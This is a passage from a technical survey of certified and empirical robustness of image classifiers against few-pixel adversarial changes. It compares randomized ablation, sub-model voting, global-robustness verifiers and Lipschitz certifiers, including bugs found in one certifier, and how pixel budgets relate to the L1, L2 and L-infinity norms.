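The test images were digits in which every pixel is black or white. Certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct label and a certificate for k pixels, was 92.1% at k = 1, 77.4% at k = 2 and 52.4% at k = 4. The average certified radius was 3.46 pixels, which is a lower bound on the voting classifier's global robustness on the test set.

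Lee and colleagues also tried every change of one or two pixels on these digits. The true robust accuracy was 95.4% at k = 1 and 92.6% at k = 2, where the certified accuracy was 15 percentage points lower. The certificate cannot be tighter without more information about the network, because it must hold for every network that would produce the same votes.

On ImageNet they certified 53.8% of the photographs against a change to one colour value and 39.4% against two. The median is therefore one colour value, compared with 16 whole pixels for Levine and Feizi's method. Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to what the network can learn from each copy. A network that sees random replacements does not know which values are genuine. In their calculation for an ImageNet-sized image, a copy with hidden values carries about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and a copy with random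 replacements about 51,000, although both keep roughly a tenth of the values. (The calculation treats all possible images as equally likely, which photographs are not.)

### Using the runner-up and the top three labels

Levine and Feizi estimate only the winner's share and treat all other votes as belonging to a single rival. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, estimate the shares of all labels together and use the winner's lead over the runner-up. This raised certified accuracy at five pixels from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet, with 500 test images from each. They also proved a slightly larger radius for the same shares, which no method can improve on without assumptions about the network, but found that it makes a negligible difference in practice.

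Their main result covers classifiers that return several labels, such as the three with the most votes. To push the correct label out of the top three, an attacker has to lift three rivals above it. Those rivals must share the votes that the attack switches, so the label stays in the top three if

p − Δ > (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + Δ) / 3,

where p is its own share and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the largest shares of other labels. With 1,000 visible pixels on ImageNet and five changed pixels, Δ is about 0.096. Suppose the correct label has a share of 0.40 and its closest rivals have 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The lead of 0.05 is far too small to certify first place. But the left side of the condition is 0.304 and the right side is 0.199, so the label is certain to stay in the top three.

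When an attacker could change up to five pixels, the correct label was guaranteed to be among the top three predictions for 78.0% of the CIFAR-10 images and 69.2% of the ImageNet photographs.

### Splitting the pixels among sub-models

If each pixel belongs to exactly one voter, the certificate needs no random sampling and so holds with certainty. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, divide the pixels among small networks, train each on its own pixels only, and let them vote on the label. Changing one pixel can then switch at most one vote. If 40 of 60 networks vote for "7" and 15 for "9", moving 12 votes from "7" to "9" still leaves "7" ahead by 28 to 27, so changing any 12 pixels cannot change the label. In general, the certified number of pixels is half of the winner's lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties.

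The earlier classifier that outputs "white" if at least five of nine pixels are bright works the same way, with nine one-pixel voters. For an all-white image, counting votes gives the exact safe radius of 4, whereas counting separate sufficient sets gave only 0.

Hammoudeh and Lowd give every sub-model regularly spaced pixels from the whole image, which raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 15.6 points compared with dividing the pixels randomly. With 115 sub-models, each one receives only about nine of an image's 1,024 pixels.

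They also add a run-off, because first-round votes for labels outside the top two do nothing to protect the winner. In the run-off, every sub-model chooses between the two finalists according to its scores for them. If the result is 41 to 19, switching ten sub-models still leaves the winner ahead by 31 to 29. The attacker could also try to keep the winner out of the run-off or bring in a stronger opponent, so the certificate is the smallest of the pixel limits proven for these three attacks. The run-off raised the median certificate from 9 to 12 pixels on MNIST and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10.

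Hammoudeh and Lowd compare these medians with 10 pixels for Jia and colleagues' version of randomized ablation on both datasets. On MNIST, the advantage therefore comes entirely from the run-off. Dividing the pixels into separate sets does not itself reduce the attacker's influence. Twelve changed pixels can reach 20% of 60 sub-models, but only about 18% of random copies that show equally many pixels, because some copies contain more than one changed pixel.

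The same certificate covers attacks on the training data. If an attacker changes certain pixel positions in every training image as well as in the test image, each position still affects only one sub-model.

### Accuracy and running cost

| Dataset | Method | Pixels shown or sub-models | Accuracy without attack | Median certified pixels | Network runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Levine and Feizi | 45 pixels | 96.7% | 8 | 11,000 |
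| MNIST | Jia and colleagues | 25 pixels | 93.1% | 10 | 100,000 |
| MNIST | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 60 sub-models | 87.2% | 12 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | Levine and Feizi | 75 pixels | 78.3% | 7 | 11,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Jia and colleagues | 15 pixels | 64.7% | 10 | 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hammoudeh and Lowd | 115 sub-models | 62.4% | 13 | 115 |
| ImageNet | Levine and Feizi | 1,000 pixels | 61.0% | 16 | 11,000 |

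The rows for Jia and colleagues' method come from tests by Hammoudeh and Lowd, who chose the settings with the highest medians. Larger certificates go with lower accuracy here, but accuracy also differs between methods with the same median. At a median of 10 pixels, Hammoudeh and Lowd's classifier is more accurate than randomized ablation, with 96.1% against 93.1% on MNIST and 75.0% against 64.7% on CIFAR-10.

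Hiding pixels lowers the accuracy of all these classifiers. Without hidden pixels, the networks that Levine and Feizi used reach 93.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet.

On a desktop computer, randomized ablation took 5.4 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image, or 15 hours for the full test set of 10,000. The sub-models took 0.0073 seconds per image, or 73 seconds for the full set. Training the sub-models on one machine took about ten times as long as training for randomized ablation, although they can be trained in parallel. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test ImageNet.

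*RRISE* (2026) suggests a way to avoid the repeated runs. It trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses a one-time calibration to turn the predictions into radii that hold with high probability. The method is for Gaussian noise and the L2 norm, so a version for hidden pixels would need its own calibration. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends the voting approach to attacks that alter discrete and continuous inputs together.

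*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) introduces Box-NN, a classifier that does not use voting. It represents each label by boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, and gives an image the label of the box whose limits it breaks at the fewest pixels. Suppose an image breaks the limits of its own label's nearest box at 3 pixels and those of any other label's box at 20 or more. Changing 8 pixels can raise the first count to at most 11 and lower the second to no lower than 12, so the label stays the same. Pal and colleagues report better certificates than earlier methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

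Some certificates with high scores apply only to a much narrower attack. *CertMask* (2025) masks parts of the image to defend against a patch, a connected block of changed pixels. It reports 75.5% robust accuracy against patches that cover 2% of the image. Two changed pixels in opposite corners do not fit into such a patch, so this result guarantees a safe radius of only 1 when the attacker can choose which pixels to change.

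### The certificate applies to the vote

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, points out that randomized smoothing turns the model into a smoothed classifier and certifies that classifier. Hiding pixels does the same. The network inside Levine and Feizi's classifier never receives a complete image during the vote, so every certificate would remain correct even if the network changed its label whenever a complete image had one white corner pixel.

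The medians in the table are therefore lower bounds for a different classifier, which has its own accuracy and compute requirements. They cannot supply missing bounds for an ordinary ResNet-18 or ResNet-50.

The tightness of a certificate has to be judged by attacks on the classifier it describes. Levine and Feizi compare their certified median of 8 pixels on MNIST with the size of successful attacks on unprotected networks, and take the similarity as a sign that the certificate is tight. They also ran an attack called Pointwise against the voting classifier on 275 digits. It needed a median of 31 pixels, even though they counted an abstention as a success. Schott and colleagues had earlier reported a median of 9 pixels for the same attack on an ordinary network. The voting classifier's median safe radius could therefore be anywhere from 8 to about 30 pixels.

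## Guarantees for every possible input

A whole-domain guarantee, unlike a mean safe radius, covers every image the pixels can form, including pure noise. A 28 by 28 grid with 256 shades per pixel can show about 10^1,888 different images, so a proof has to treat the image itself as an unknown.

### Comparing two runs of the network

Local robustness fixes one image and asks whether any nearby image gets a different label. Global robustness lets both images vary. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call a network (ε, δ)-globally robust for an output score f if every pair of inputs x and y satisfies the following condition:

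if |x_i − y_i| ≤ ε for every input value i, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ.

A counterexample is a pair of inputs, and checking it takes two runs of the network. Replacing the condition on x and y with "x and y differ in at most k pixels" gives a version for pixel budgets.

This definition limits only how far a score can move. But if it holds for every score, one label's lead over another can change by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.5, an image keeps its label if that label leads by more than 1. The 2δ limit overestimates the change if the two scores tend to rise and fall together, so bounding their difference directly gives a tighter limit.

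### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

No classifier that uses at least two labels satisfies the simplest guarantee for every possible input, which is that changing one pixel never changes the label of any image.

To see why, take an image a with label A and an image b with a different label, each with n pixels. Let z_i be the image that takes its first i pixels from b and the rest from a, so that z₀ is a and z_n is b. Since z₀ has label A and z_n does not, there must be some i for which z_{i−1} has label A and z_i does not. These two images differ in a single pixel, so both have a safe radius of 0.

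For example, the nine-pixel classifier from earlier outputs "white" if at least five pixels are bright. Turning an all-black image white one pixel at a time changes the label at the fifth pixel. An image with four bright pixels therefore has a safe radius of 0.

The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, so it also applies to networks trained against sparse attacks and to classifiers that vote on partly hidden images. Such fragile images are also easy to find by repeatedly halving the sequence. If the halfway image still has label A, the second half contains a flip, and otherwise the first half does. For 784-pixel images, this search takes at most ten runs of the network. The resulting image may be a meaningless blend, such as the top of a 1 above the bottom of a 7, which a test set would be unlikely to contain.

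### Requiring stability only for confident inputs

Blends like these often lie near a boundary between two labels, where the network's scores for both are close. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, therefore require a stable label only for inputs with a large margin. An arbitrary input has no correct label, so in this section the margin is the score of the label that the network chooses minus the next highest score. For a pixel budget k and a threshold m, their property becomes:

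if x has a margin of at least m, and y differs from x in at most k pixels, then y has the same label as x.

The lower the threshold, the more images the guarantee covers, but any successful attack limits how low the threshold can be. For example, if changing one pixel alters the label of an image with a margin of 6, the threshold for k = 1 must be above 6. If the threshold is above the largest margin the network can produce, the guarantee is true but useless because it covers no images.

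*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the network's confidence instead of its margin and compares two versions of the property. The asymmetric version requires only x to be confident, as above. The symmetric version applies only if the network is confident about both x and y. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a small change turns a "dog" at 95% confidence into a "cat" at 60%. The asymmetric version forbids this, but the symmetric version allows it because 60% is below the threshold.

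Athavale and colleagues argue that the symmetric version is often sufficient in practice, because a system can reject low-confidence predictions or send them to a person. However, the symmetric version does not stop an attacker from forcing such rejections.

### How far apart confident images must be

An asymmetric guarantee for k pixels implies that confident images with different labels differ in at least 2k + 1 pixels. Suppose two such images, a and b, differed in at most 2k pixels. Copying half of the differing pixels, rounded up, from b into a would give a blend that differs from each image in at most k pixels. Under the guarantee, the blend would have both a's label and b's label, which is impossible.

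The nine-pixel classifier meets this limit exactly. Let its scores be the numbers of bright and dark pixels. An image keeps its label under any two changes if at least seven pixels are bright or at least seven are dark, which means the scores differ by at least 5. With this margin, a confident white image has at least seven bright pixels and a confident black image has at most two, so they differ in at least five pixels, which is 2k + 1 for k = 2.

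The symmetric guarantee implies a difference of only k + 1 pixels. The proof above fails for this guarantee because the blend may have low confidence, in which case the guarantee does not apply to it.

Error-correcting codes have the same two distances. If any two codewords differ in at least 2k + 1 places, a receiver can correct k errors. If they differ in at least k + 1 places, the receiver can only detect that an error occurred. Similarly, an asymmetric guarantee ensures that a confident image keeps its label under attack, while a symmetric guarantee ensures only that it keeps its label or loses its high confidence.

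This also gives a quick upper limit on what any verifier could prove. If an image confidently classified as a 1 and an image confidently classified as a 7 differ in 41 pixels, no asymmetric guarantee at that confidence threshold can cover changes to more than 20 pixels.

### Which changes the verifiers cover

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier is VHAGaR, Athavale and colleagues' is TwoSafe, and Fukuda and colleagues' is SABRE.

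| Verifier | Changes it covers | What it proves | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHAGaR (2024) | Changes within a square of pixels, L-infinity, brightness, contrast, shifts, rotations | No change of label above a margin threshold | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 20 to 2,077 neurons |
| TwoSafe (June 2026) | At most ε for each input value | No change of label above a confidence threshold | Four datasets without images, with 7 to 500 ReLU units |
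| SABRE (August 2026) | At most ε for each input value (L-infinity) | A score changes by at most δ | 817 problems from aircraft collision avoidance, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs |

Only VHAGaR limits which pixels may change. A limit of ε on the change to every pixel value cannot replace this, because an attacker who may change a limited number of pixels can turn a black pixel white. ε would therefore have to be 1, which would let the attacker replace the whole image.

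### VHAGaR and two linked copies

VHAGaR looks for the largest margin an image can have while some allowed change can still alter its label. The threshold for a guarantee lies just above that margin. The search is a mixed-integer problem like those for single images, but with two copies of the network, one for the original image and one for the changed image. Additional conditions link the two images. For a black square, they set the pixels inside the square to 0 in the changed image and keep all other pixels the same in both.

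Each ReLU unit can need a 0-or-1 switch in both copies, so a network with 550 units can need 1,100 switches. VHAGaR reduces the work by finding units whose values in the two copies are related. In one example, the attacker blackens a corner pixel of a 4 by 4 image, and only one of four convolutional units takes that pixel as input. The other three must have the same values in both copies, so each pair of switches reduces to one. The weight from the pixel to the remaining unit is positive, so blackening the pixel cannot raise that unit's value. This relation carries over to later layers, which rules out more combinations of switch settings.

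The solver's starting point comes from an attack on many images at once. The attack takes up to 10,000 images with a wide range of margins and adjusts them all by gradient steps to try to raise each image's margin while making the network misclassify its changed version. The best pair of an image and its changed version gives a lower bound on the threshold. The solver first tries the ReLU states that most successful pairs share.

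The solver then raises the lower bound by finding better pairs and lowers the upper bound by ruling out larger margins. If it stops early, the upper bound is still a valid threshold for a guarantee. For a black 3 by 3 square on the 550-neuron digit network, VHAGaR's bounds met at 9% of the largest possible margin in under a minute. Without the relations between units and the attack, the bounds were still apart, at 4% and 24%, after three hours.

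The next table gives thresholds for changes to a square near the centre of the image. Each pixel in the square may take any value. The thresholds are percentages of the largest margin the network can produce. A range means that the lower and upper bounds had not met.

| Network | Neurons | Largest margin in the dataset | 3 by 3 square | 5 by 5 square | 9 by 9 square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3×50 PGD | 100 | 73% | 61–62% | 85% | 93% |
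| MNIST, conv1 | 550 | 30% | 13% | 26–27% | 36% |
| MNIST, conv2 | 2,077 | 42% | 13% | 27–28% | 61% |
| Fashion-MNIST, conv1 | 550 | 46% | 11% | 19% | 52–53% |
| CIFAR-10, conv1 | 664 | 43% | 14–22% | 29–34% | 51–62% |

For 9 by 9 squares, every threshold is above the largest margin of any image in the dataset, so a typical guarantee covers none of them. These thresholds are averages over pairs of an original label and a wrong label, and some pairs have much lower thresholds. For example, a black 5 by 5 square cannot turn a "5" with a margin above 2 into a "4", but the margin must be above 13 to rule out a "0". A guarantee against every wrong label requires a margin above the highest threshold for the original label.

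The same percentage can correspond to quite different margins in different networks. In the two convolutional digit networks, 13% is a margin of about 5 for conv1 and about 19 for conv2. If softmax converts the ten scores into confidences, a margin of 5 gives a confidence of at least 0.94, and a margin of 19 gives one above 0.9999999.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also compared VHAGaR with Marabou, a general verifier that they extended to search for the threshold. Averaged over all perturbations, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was 1.9 percentage points for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou. All of Marabou's upper bounds were above 100%, so its guarantees covered no inputs.

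Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also tested a sampling approach based on the idea behind L0-TRE. They took 70,000 dataset images and recorded the largest margin at which a change altered the label. For a 3 by 3 square on conv1, this gave 6%, less than half the true threshold of 13%. On average, VHAGaR's lower bounds were 9.2 times as high as those from sampling. The images that set the true threshold may be noise that no camera or scanner would produce. But excluding noise would require a formal description of meaningful images, which they note does not generally exist.

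### From squares to a pixel budget

The smallest square in the experiments contains nine pixels, and blackening a single pixel appears only as a worked example. But VHAGaR does accept one-pixel squares. Running it once for each of the 784 positions, with any new value allowed, would give a whole-domain guarantee for k = 1, with the highest of the 784 results as the threshold.

One of their experiments already implies such a guarantee for images that conv1 labels "0". They divided the digit image into 49 squares of 4 by 4 pixels and computed a threshold for arbitrary changes within each. Any single pixel lies in one of these squares, so the highest of the 49 upper bounds is a valid threshold for k = 1. This threshold is probably higher than necessary, because each bound covers changes to all 16 pixels in a square at once.

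The same squares do not give a guarantee for k = 2. Each square contains 120 pairs of pixels, so together the squares cover less than 2% of all pairs in the image. The two pixels of every other pair are in different squares.

A mixed-integer problem could include the budget directly. One would add a switch s_i for each grey pixel and require

|x_i − y_i| ≤ s_i and s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n ≤ k.

On conv1, this would add 784 switches to a problem that already has as many as 1,100. It would also remove much of VHAGaR's advantage, because no convolutional unit is certain to have the same value in both copies if the changed pixels can be anywhere. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do not test this version.

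### Differential zonotopes

TwoSafe replaces the exact search with a faster approximation. It describes a set of inputs as a zonotope, which is a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Applying weighted sums to a zonotope gives another zonotope, with no approximation error. Each ReLU unit that needs a linear relaxation adds a new direction to account for the relaxation's error.

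Approximating the two runs separately discards information about how they are related. For example, a unit's approximation might contain an error term of 0.5e, where e can be anywhere between −1 and 1. If both runs receive the same input, their true difference is 0, but each run has its own e, so subtracting one approximation from the other gives a range from −1 to 1. A differential zonotope tracks the difference as a separate quantity through every layer, and in this example it gives exactly 0.

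For global robustness, the two inputs may also differ slightly from the start. Suppose an input value lies between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1. TwoSafe writes the two versions of this value as

x = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₂ and y = 0.5 + 0.45e₁ + 0.05e₃.

The shared term moves x and y together across the range, and the separate terms let them differ by up to 0.1. Athavale and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that this form covers exactly the allowed pairs.

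If the bounds are too loose for a proof, TwoSafe splits the problem by dividing the range of one of the numbers e. This gives two overlapping sets that together contain every pair. Cutting the input range at 0.5 would miss pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51, because neither half contains both values.

For each part, TwoSafe checks every pair of different labels with a linear program. A confidence above τ implies that the label's score exceeds every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for τ = 0.9. This condition is linear in the scores, so the linear program can use it. If no point in the approximation satisfies the conditions for any pair of labels, the property holds.

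The largest network they tested recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor readings between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.01, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric property for τ = 0.99 in 2.5 seconds, but timed out at τ = 0.9. It proved the symmetric property at τ = 0.9 in about 11 seconds and found a counterexample at τ = 0.6. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU units, it proved the asymmetric property for ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.7 in just under two hours. They did not find any input that this network classifies confidently enough for the guarantee to apply, so the guarantee may cover no inputs.

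Athavale and colleagues compare TwoSafe with an earlier tool tested on networks with up to 15 ReLU units, and state that global verifiers had been limited to tens of neurons. They overlook VHAGaR, which two years earlier had found thresholds for a 2,077-neuron digit classifier, including thresholds for L-infinity changes.

TwoSafe's algorithm accepts a separate ε for each input value, so it could perhaps handle a chosen set of pixels by setting ε = 0 for all the others. For a pixel that an attacker may set freely, ε would be 1 and the shared term in the formulas above would be 0, so x and y would be independent. A pixel budget would still require one proof for every set of pixels, or for every block of a covering design.

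### Branch and bound on differences

SABRE also tracks the difference between the two runs, but splits the problem at individual units. Since a ReLU function never falls and never rises faster than its input, the difference between its two outputs always lies between 0 and the difference between its two inputs. The possible pairs of input and output differences form two triangles that meet at zero. A linear relaxation has to enclose both triangles, so it also includes points outside them. If the input difference ranges from −1 to 1, the relaxation allows an output difference of up to 0.5 even when the two inputs are equal.

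Earlier branch-and-bound methods split on whether a unit's input is positive or negative in one run. SABRE splits on whether the difference between the runs is positive or negative, so each case contains only one triangle. In a tiny example network, splitting on one run's input bounds the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on the difference gives −0.067 to 0.15.

SABRE uses the dual of the linear program to estimate how much each unit loosens the final bound, and chooses where to split based on these estimates. Fukuda and colleagues report that it solved more of the 817 problems in less time than methods that split on single runs. SABRE may still fail to prove a true property, because the triangles remain approximations after every split.

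### Networks with a Lipschitz bound

Another approach avoids searching over pairs of inputs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, build on a training method by Leino and colleagues that keeps the network's Lipschitz constants small. For every two labels i and j, a bound L_ij limits how fast the difference between their scores can change as the input moves. If the network chooses label j for an input x, no change of L2 length ε or less can alter the label, provided that

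f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε · L_ij for every other label i.

The operator norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. ReLU units never increase the distance between two vectors, so multiplying the norms of all layers before the last gives a Lipschitz bound for that part of the network. Multiplying this bound by the length of the difference between the last layer's weights for labels j and i gives L_ij. For example, if two hidden layers have norms of 1.5 and 2 and that length is 0.5, then L_ij is 1.5, and the score of label j must exceed that of label i by more than 1.5 for a guarantee at ε = 1.

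The bounds need computing only once, and checking an input at run time then takes a few subtractions and comparisons. Because the bounds hold for every input, they also give a whole-domain guarantee of the asymmetric kind. Any input with a large enough lead is safe, even if no one has tested it.

An L2 certificate also covers scattered pixels, since changing k grey pixels moves an image by at most √k in the L2 norm. Tobler and colleagues use ε = 1.58 for digits, so a certificate at that value covers changes to any two pixels. However, multiplying the worst cases of all layers can greatly overestimate how fast the scores change, and a higher estimate increases the required lead.

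### Certifiers that approved unsafe outputs

Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in Leino and colleagues' implementation.

One bug in the certifier made the computed Lipschitz constants far too small for networks with small weights. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel out, so the true constants stay essentially the same. The certifier still reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of those images.

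Another bug made the certifier accept any output in which all scores were equal. No class leads in such an output, so the smallest change could alter the label. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs that produced all-zero scores on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and the certifier approved them for every ε. In the remaining bug, floating-point rounding could reduce the computed constants to 0 when weights were tiny.

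The underlying method estimates operator norms by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weights and measures how much the vector stretches. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early can give a value too small for a guarantee.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The certifier computes upper bounds on the norms with a different algorithm and uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The proofs cover both the computation of the bounds and the run-time check, but they don't cover some floating-point issues.

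## How pixel counts compare with the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms

The digit certificates of Tobler and colleagues hold in the L2 norm but also cover arbitrary changes to two grey pixels. Such overlap is rare because the norms restrict an attacker differently. If an attack changes the values of an image by d₁, d₂, …, its L1 size is |d₁| + |d₂| + …, its L2 size is the square root of d₁² + d₂² + …, and its L-infinity size is the largest |dᵢ|. A pixel budget limits only how many pixels change, while an L-infinity budget limits only how much each value changes. L1 and L2 budgets limit a total, which can come from a few large changes or many small ones.

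### Converting one budget into another

An attack on k colour pixels changes at most 3k values by at most 1 each, so its L1 size is at most 3k and its L2 size at most √(3k). The table gives the sizes of three changes to a CIFAR-10 image. The shift of 8/255 is a common L-infinity budget for this dataset.

| Change | Pixels changed | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
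| 20 pixels from black to white | 20 | 60 | 7.75 | 1 |
| Every colour value by 8/255 | 1,024 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

Which of two attacks is smaller can depend on the norm. For example, turning one black pixel white and slightly changing every pixel have almost the same L2 size, but the second attack is 32 times as large as the first in the L1 norm and 1/32 as large in the L-infinity norm.

An L2 certificate covers every change to k colour pixels if its radius is at least √(3k), which is 1.73 for one pixel and 7.75 for 20. A typical L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is too small for even one pixel. The exact radius needed depends on the image. A mid-grey pixel can change by at most 0.5 in each colour, or 0.87 in the L2 norm, so an image made only of such pixels would need half the radius. But a single pure black or white pixel raises the radius needed for k = 1 to 1.73.

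An L-infinity certificate of 8/255 does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who can set even one pixel to any value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can always move a pixel by at least 0.5, about 16 times as far as the certificate allows.

Pixel certificates, however, don't convert to certificates in the L1, L2 or L-infinity norms. A safe radius of six pixels does not rule out an attack that changes seven pixels by 0.001 or less each, so it guarantees no radius above zero in any of those norms.

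### What each norm costs to test

In an appendix to the 2018 version, Ruan and colleagues give a mainly technical reason why other norms are more popular. Attacks follow gradients, and the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are continuous and differentiable, while the pixel count is not. This is roughly right, although the L1 norm has no derivative where a value is unchanged. The attacks mostly need the gradient of the network's loss, which exists whichever norm is used. The norm matters when the attack has to return to the allowed set after a step. With L-infinity, the attack only has to clip each value to within ε of the original, but with a pixel budget it has to undo most of the step.

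For the same possible error, gradients also predict a larger effect from an L-infinity change than from a pixel change. The error bound in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* grows with the square of the L2 size of a change. That square is 3 when one pixel goes from black to white and 3.02 when every value shifts by 8/255, so the possible errors are nearly the same if the gradient changes equally fast in both cases. But if every value has a gradient of size g, the gradient predicts a margin change of 3g for the single pixel and 96g for the shift. The gradient may change faster when all values move together, which would reduce this advantage. An L-infinity attack can also split its shift into many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

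For a verifier, the main difference is that a pixel budget creates more cases to check. The images within ε of an original in the L-infinity norm form a single box, with one interval per value, and linear relaxation can bound the network's output over that box in one pass. A budget of k pixels gives one box for every set of k pixels. In the IJCAI version, Ruan and colleagues state that verifiers for other distances, including those that use mixed-integer programming, are inefficient for pixel counts. Later tools such as FocusBranch reduce the work by grouping the pixel sets.

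L-infinity verifiers can instead group images. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, present BaVerLy, a verifier that settles whether each image in a test set is robust at a given ε. Simply merging the boxes of two similar digits would include too many other images. The two closest MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in the L-infinity norm, far more than the usual ε. BaVerLy therefore analyses each image separately through the early layers and merges the results at an intermediate layer, where images of the same class tend to be closer together. It proceeds as follows:

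1. Group a few images that have the same label and switch similar units on and off.
2. Analyse each image's box separately up to the chosen layer, then verify the merged set from there to the output.
3. If the proof succeeds, all images in the group are robust.
4. If it fails, pick out one image that may not be robust, analyse it alone, and continue with the rest of the group.

Larger groups save more work but fail more often, so BaVerLy learns a suitable group size as it runs. On fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying images one at a time. The average analysis took 5 hours instead of 13, and the largest speedup was 4.1 times, from 24 hours to 6.

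L0-TRE also processes many images at once, but it still runs the network on every altered image. BaVerLy saves work because one proof can cover several test images. Sharing proofs in this way might also speed up verification for pixel budgets, though Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen define their problem only for L-infinity.

Even with these savings, exact verification is difficult for deep networks in the L-infinity norm, as it is for pixel budgets. In either norm, attacks can be run on more images and much larger networks, including ImageNet classifiers.

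### Testing the same networks in two norms

Kotyan and Vargas (2019) argue in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* that every evaluation should include both pixel counts and L-infinity. They attacked CIFAR-10 networks with a gradient-free evolutionary search, using limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 pixels and L-infinity limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the share of 100 images on which the attack succeeded.

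| Network | 1 pixel | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 1/255 | 5/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 12% | 73% | 85% | 33% | 76% | 83% |
| ResNet trained against L-infinity attacks | 22% | 66% | 86% | 3% | 25% | 57% |
| WideResNet | 11% | 75% | 94% | 15% | 98% | 100% |
| AllConv | 11% | 57% | 77% | 9% | 73% | 75% |
| CapsNet | 21% | 49% | 57% | 13% | 72% | 97% |

A ten-pixel attack and a ten-step L-infinity attack are not equally strong, so a higher failure rate in one norm doesn't mean that a network is weaker in that norm. The ranking of the networks can still be compared across norms. At the largest budgets, CapsNet is better than ResNet at resisting pixel attacks but worse at resisting L-infinity attacks. Training ResNet against L-infinity attacks lowered its failure rate from 76% to 25% under L-infinity attacks at 5/255, but only from 73% to 66% under five-pixel attacks.

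These success rates are lower bounds on the true ones, and some are loose. On one network with a different defence, the search succeeded on 16% of the images when changing one pixel and on 12% when changing up to three. Every one-pixel attack also fits a three-pixel budget, so the three-pixel rate should be at least as high as the one-pixel rate. In a preliminary test, another evolutionary search found one-pixel attacks on 24% of ResNet's images, twice the share in the table.

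Kotyan and Vargas add that a classifier can fail at similar rates under two attacks but on different images. ResNet's failure rates at the largest budgets are 85% and 83%, yet on about 17% of the images only one attack succeeded. If the attacks had succeeded independently, the figure would be about 27%, so images that resist one attack are more likely than the rest to resist the other. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from searches that missed an existing adversarial image.

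They also computed the area under each network's robustness curve up to a budget of 127. If each area is the number of unbroken images summed over all budgets, dividing it by the 100 images gives an estimate of the mean safe radius, about 25 pixels for CapsNet and 7 for ResNet. In the L-infinity norm, CapsNet has the lower mean, about 4 steps against 6 for ResNet. But 12 of CapsNet's images withstood all pixel attacks up to the limit of 127, and they account for about 15 of the 25 pixels in its mean.

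Their argument against L1 and L2 is weaker. They show an image that people cannot recognise after a change with an L2 size of 356, which is below the 765 they give as the largest L2 size of a one-pixel change. But 765 is the largest L1 size, 3 × 255, and the largest L2 size is √3 × 255 ≈ 442. Since 356 is below that too, the example still shows that changes within the same L2 budget can damage an image to very different degrees. However, 356 is 1.4 when pixel values are scaled to between 0 and 1, nearly three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A large enough pixel or L-infinity budget can also make an image unrecognisable.

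Benchmarks that cover several norms usually report each one separately. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks attacks instead of classifiers. It compares 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks in 815 experiments and scores each implementation by how close it comes to the best known result for every image. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, σ-zero ranks first for L0 and DDN ranks first for L2. No attack reaches a perfect score, so combining attacks can improve an evaluation. The benchmark leaves out random searches such as Sparse-RS because they are not gradient-based. This omission matters for pixel counts, since Sparse-RS broke far more images than σ-zero on the two CIFAR-10 networks trained against few-pixel changes.

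### Does training in one norm help in another?

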